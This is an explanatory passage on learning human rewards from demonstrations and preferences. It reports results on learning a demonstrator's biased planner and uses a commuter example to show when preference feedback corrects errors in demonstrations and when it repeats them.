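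A neural network learned each demonstrator's planner. One version trained on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. A second version, which had no known rewards, started from a network that imitated perfect behaviour, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations. A robot that followed the learned rewards earned, on average, 89.5 per cent of the maximum reward with the first version and 86.4 per cent with the second. The robot earned 79.7 per cent when the same network modelled the demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational, and 67.0 per cent when it modelled the demonstrator as perfect.

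Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using an imprecise network as the planner outweighed the gain from learning the bias. That was true for a perfect demonstrator, with whom an exact planner reached 98.1 per cent. But with a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the exact planner earned only 8.7 per cent, while the first version of the network earned 91.4 per cent. Learning the bias prevented very low scores like this in the hard cases, although it did worse in the easy ones. The exact planner averaged 71.9 per cent over all twelve demonstrators.

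The team also tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator's moves in new grids with the same rewards but different walls. The results for the perfect demonstrator show that good predictions can be weak evidence that a method has learned the right reward.

| Method | Moves predicted correctly | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learn planner and rewards together from nothing | 72.4% | 2.6% |
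| The same, starting from perfect behaviour | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards first | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The exact planner's low accuracy is partly harmless, because several moves are often equally good. The top row shows the ambiguity between planner and reward in practice. Without a starting assumption about people, the network described their behaviour best but learned almost nothing about what they wanted.

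### When a second signal exposes the error

A second signal can reveal an error in the first if whatever caused that error doesn't also affect the second. After ten mornings of the short-sighted commuter's driving, the odds were 9,300 to 1 against the true reward. If she rides both routes to the end and then compares them, she knows what the motorway is worth and picks it 88 per cent of the time. About eleven such answers bring the odds back to even. A designer who fitted the drives and the answers separately would see that the two imply different rewards.

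If the software instead asks her at the junction which route she prefers, she judges the routes by the same few minutes as when she drives. Ten answers that split seven to three, as her drives did, raise the odds against the true reward to about 86 million to 1. Her answers and her drives agree, but neither contains any information about what the motorway is worth to her.

The bound on the reward's error shows the same thing. With two signals, the divergence and c each become averages over all the feedback. If half the feedback comes from a second signal with an accurate model and the same c, the bound on the squared error halves. If the second signal doesn't depend on the part of the reward that the first got wrong, its c for that part is zero, and the bound doesn't change. Clips that end before the motorway begins would therefore be useless, because both candidates predict the same answer.

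So whether preferences correct a demonstration depends on how the designer collects them.

| Problem with her drives | Preferences that expose it | Preferences that repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| She plans only a few minutes ahead | Between rides she has taken to the end | Between routes offered at the junction |
| She has never heard of the bypass | Between a bypass ride and her usual one | An open question about her favourite route |
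| She can't see cyclists in her blind spot | Between recordings from above the car | Between recordings from the driver's seat |
| She exaggerates to teach the car | Between rides, when she isn't trying to teach | Between rides, when she is |

The last row is a practical problem because people usually know that their answers will train a system. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which annotators sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach a system the norms they thought it should have. A commuter who leaves a four-second gap to teach the system may also choose the ride with the four-second gap when comparing rides.

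When preferences and demonstrations share an error, collecting more of either only strengthens the wrong conclusion. A test with a known objective can reveal some of these errors, such as her short-sightedness at the junction, but it would miss the exaggeration unless she believed the car was also learning from her during the test.
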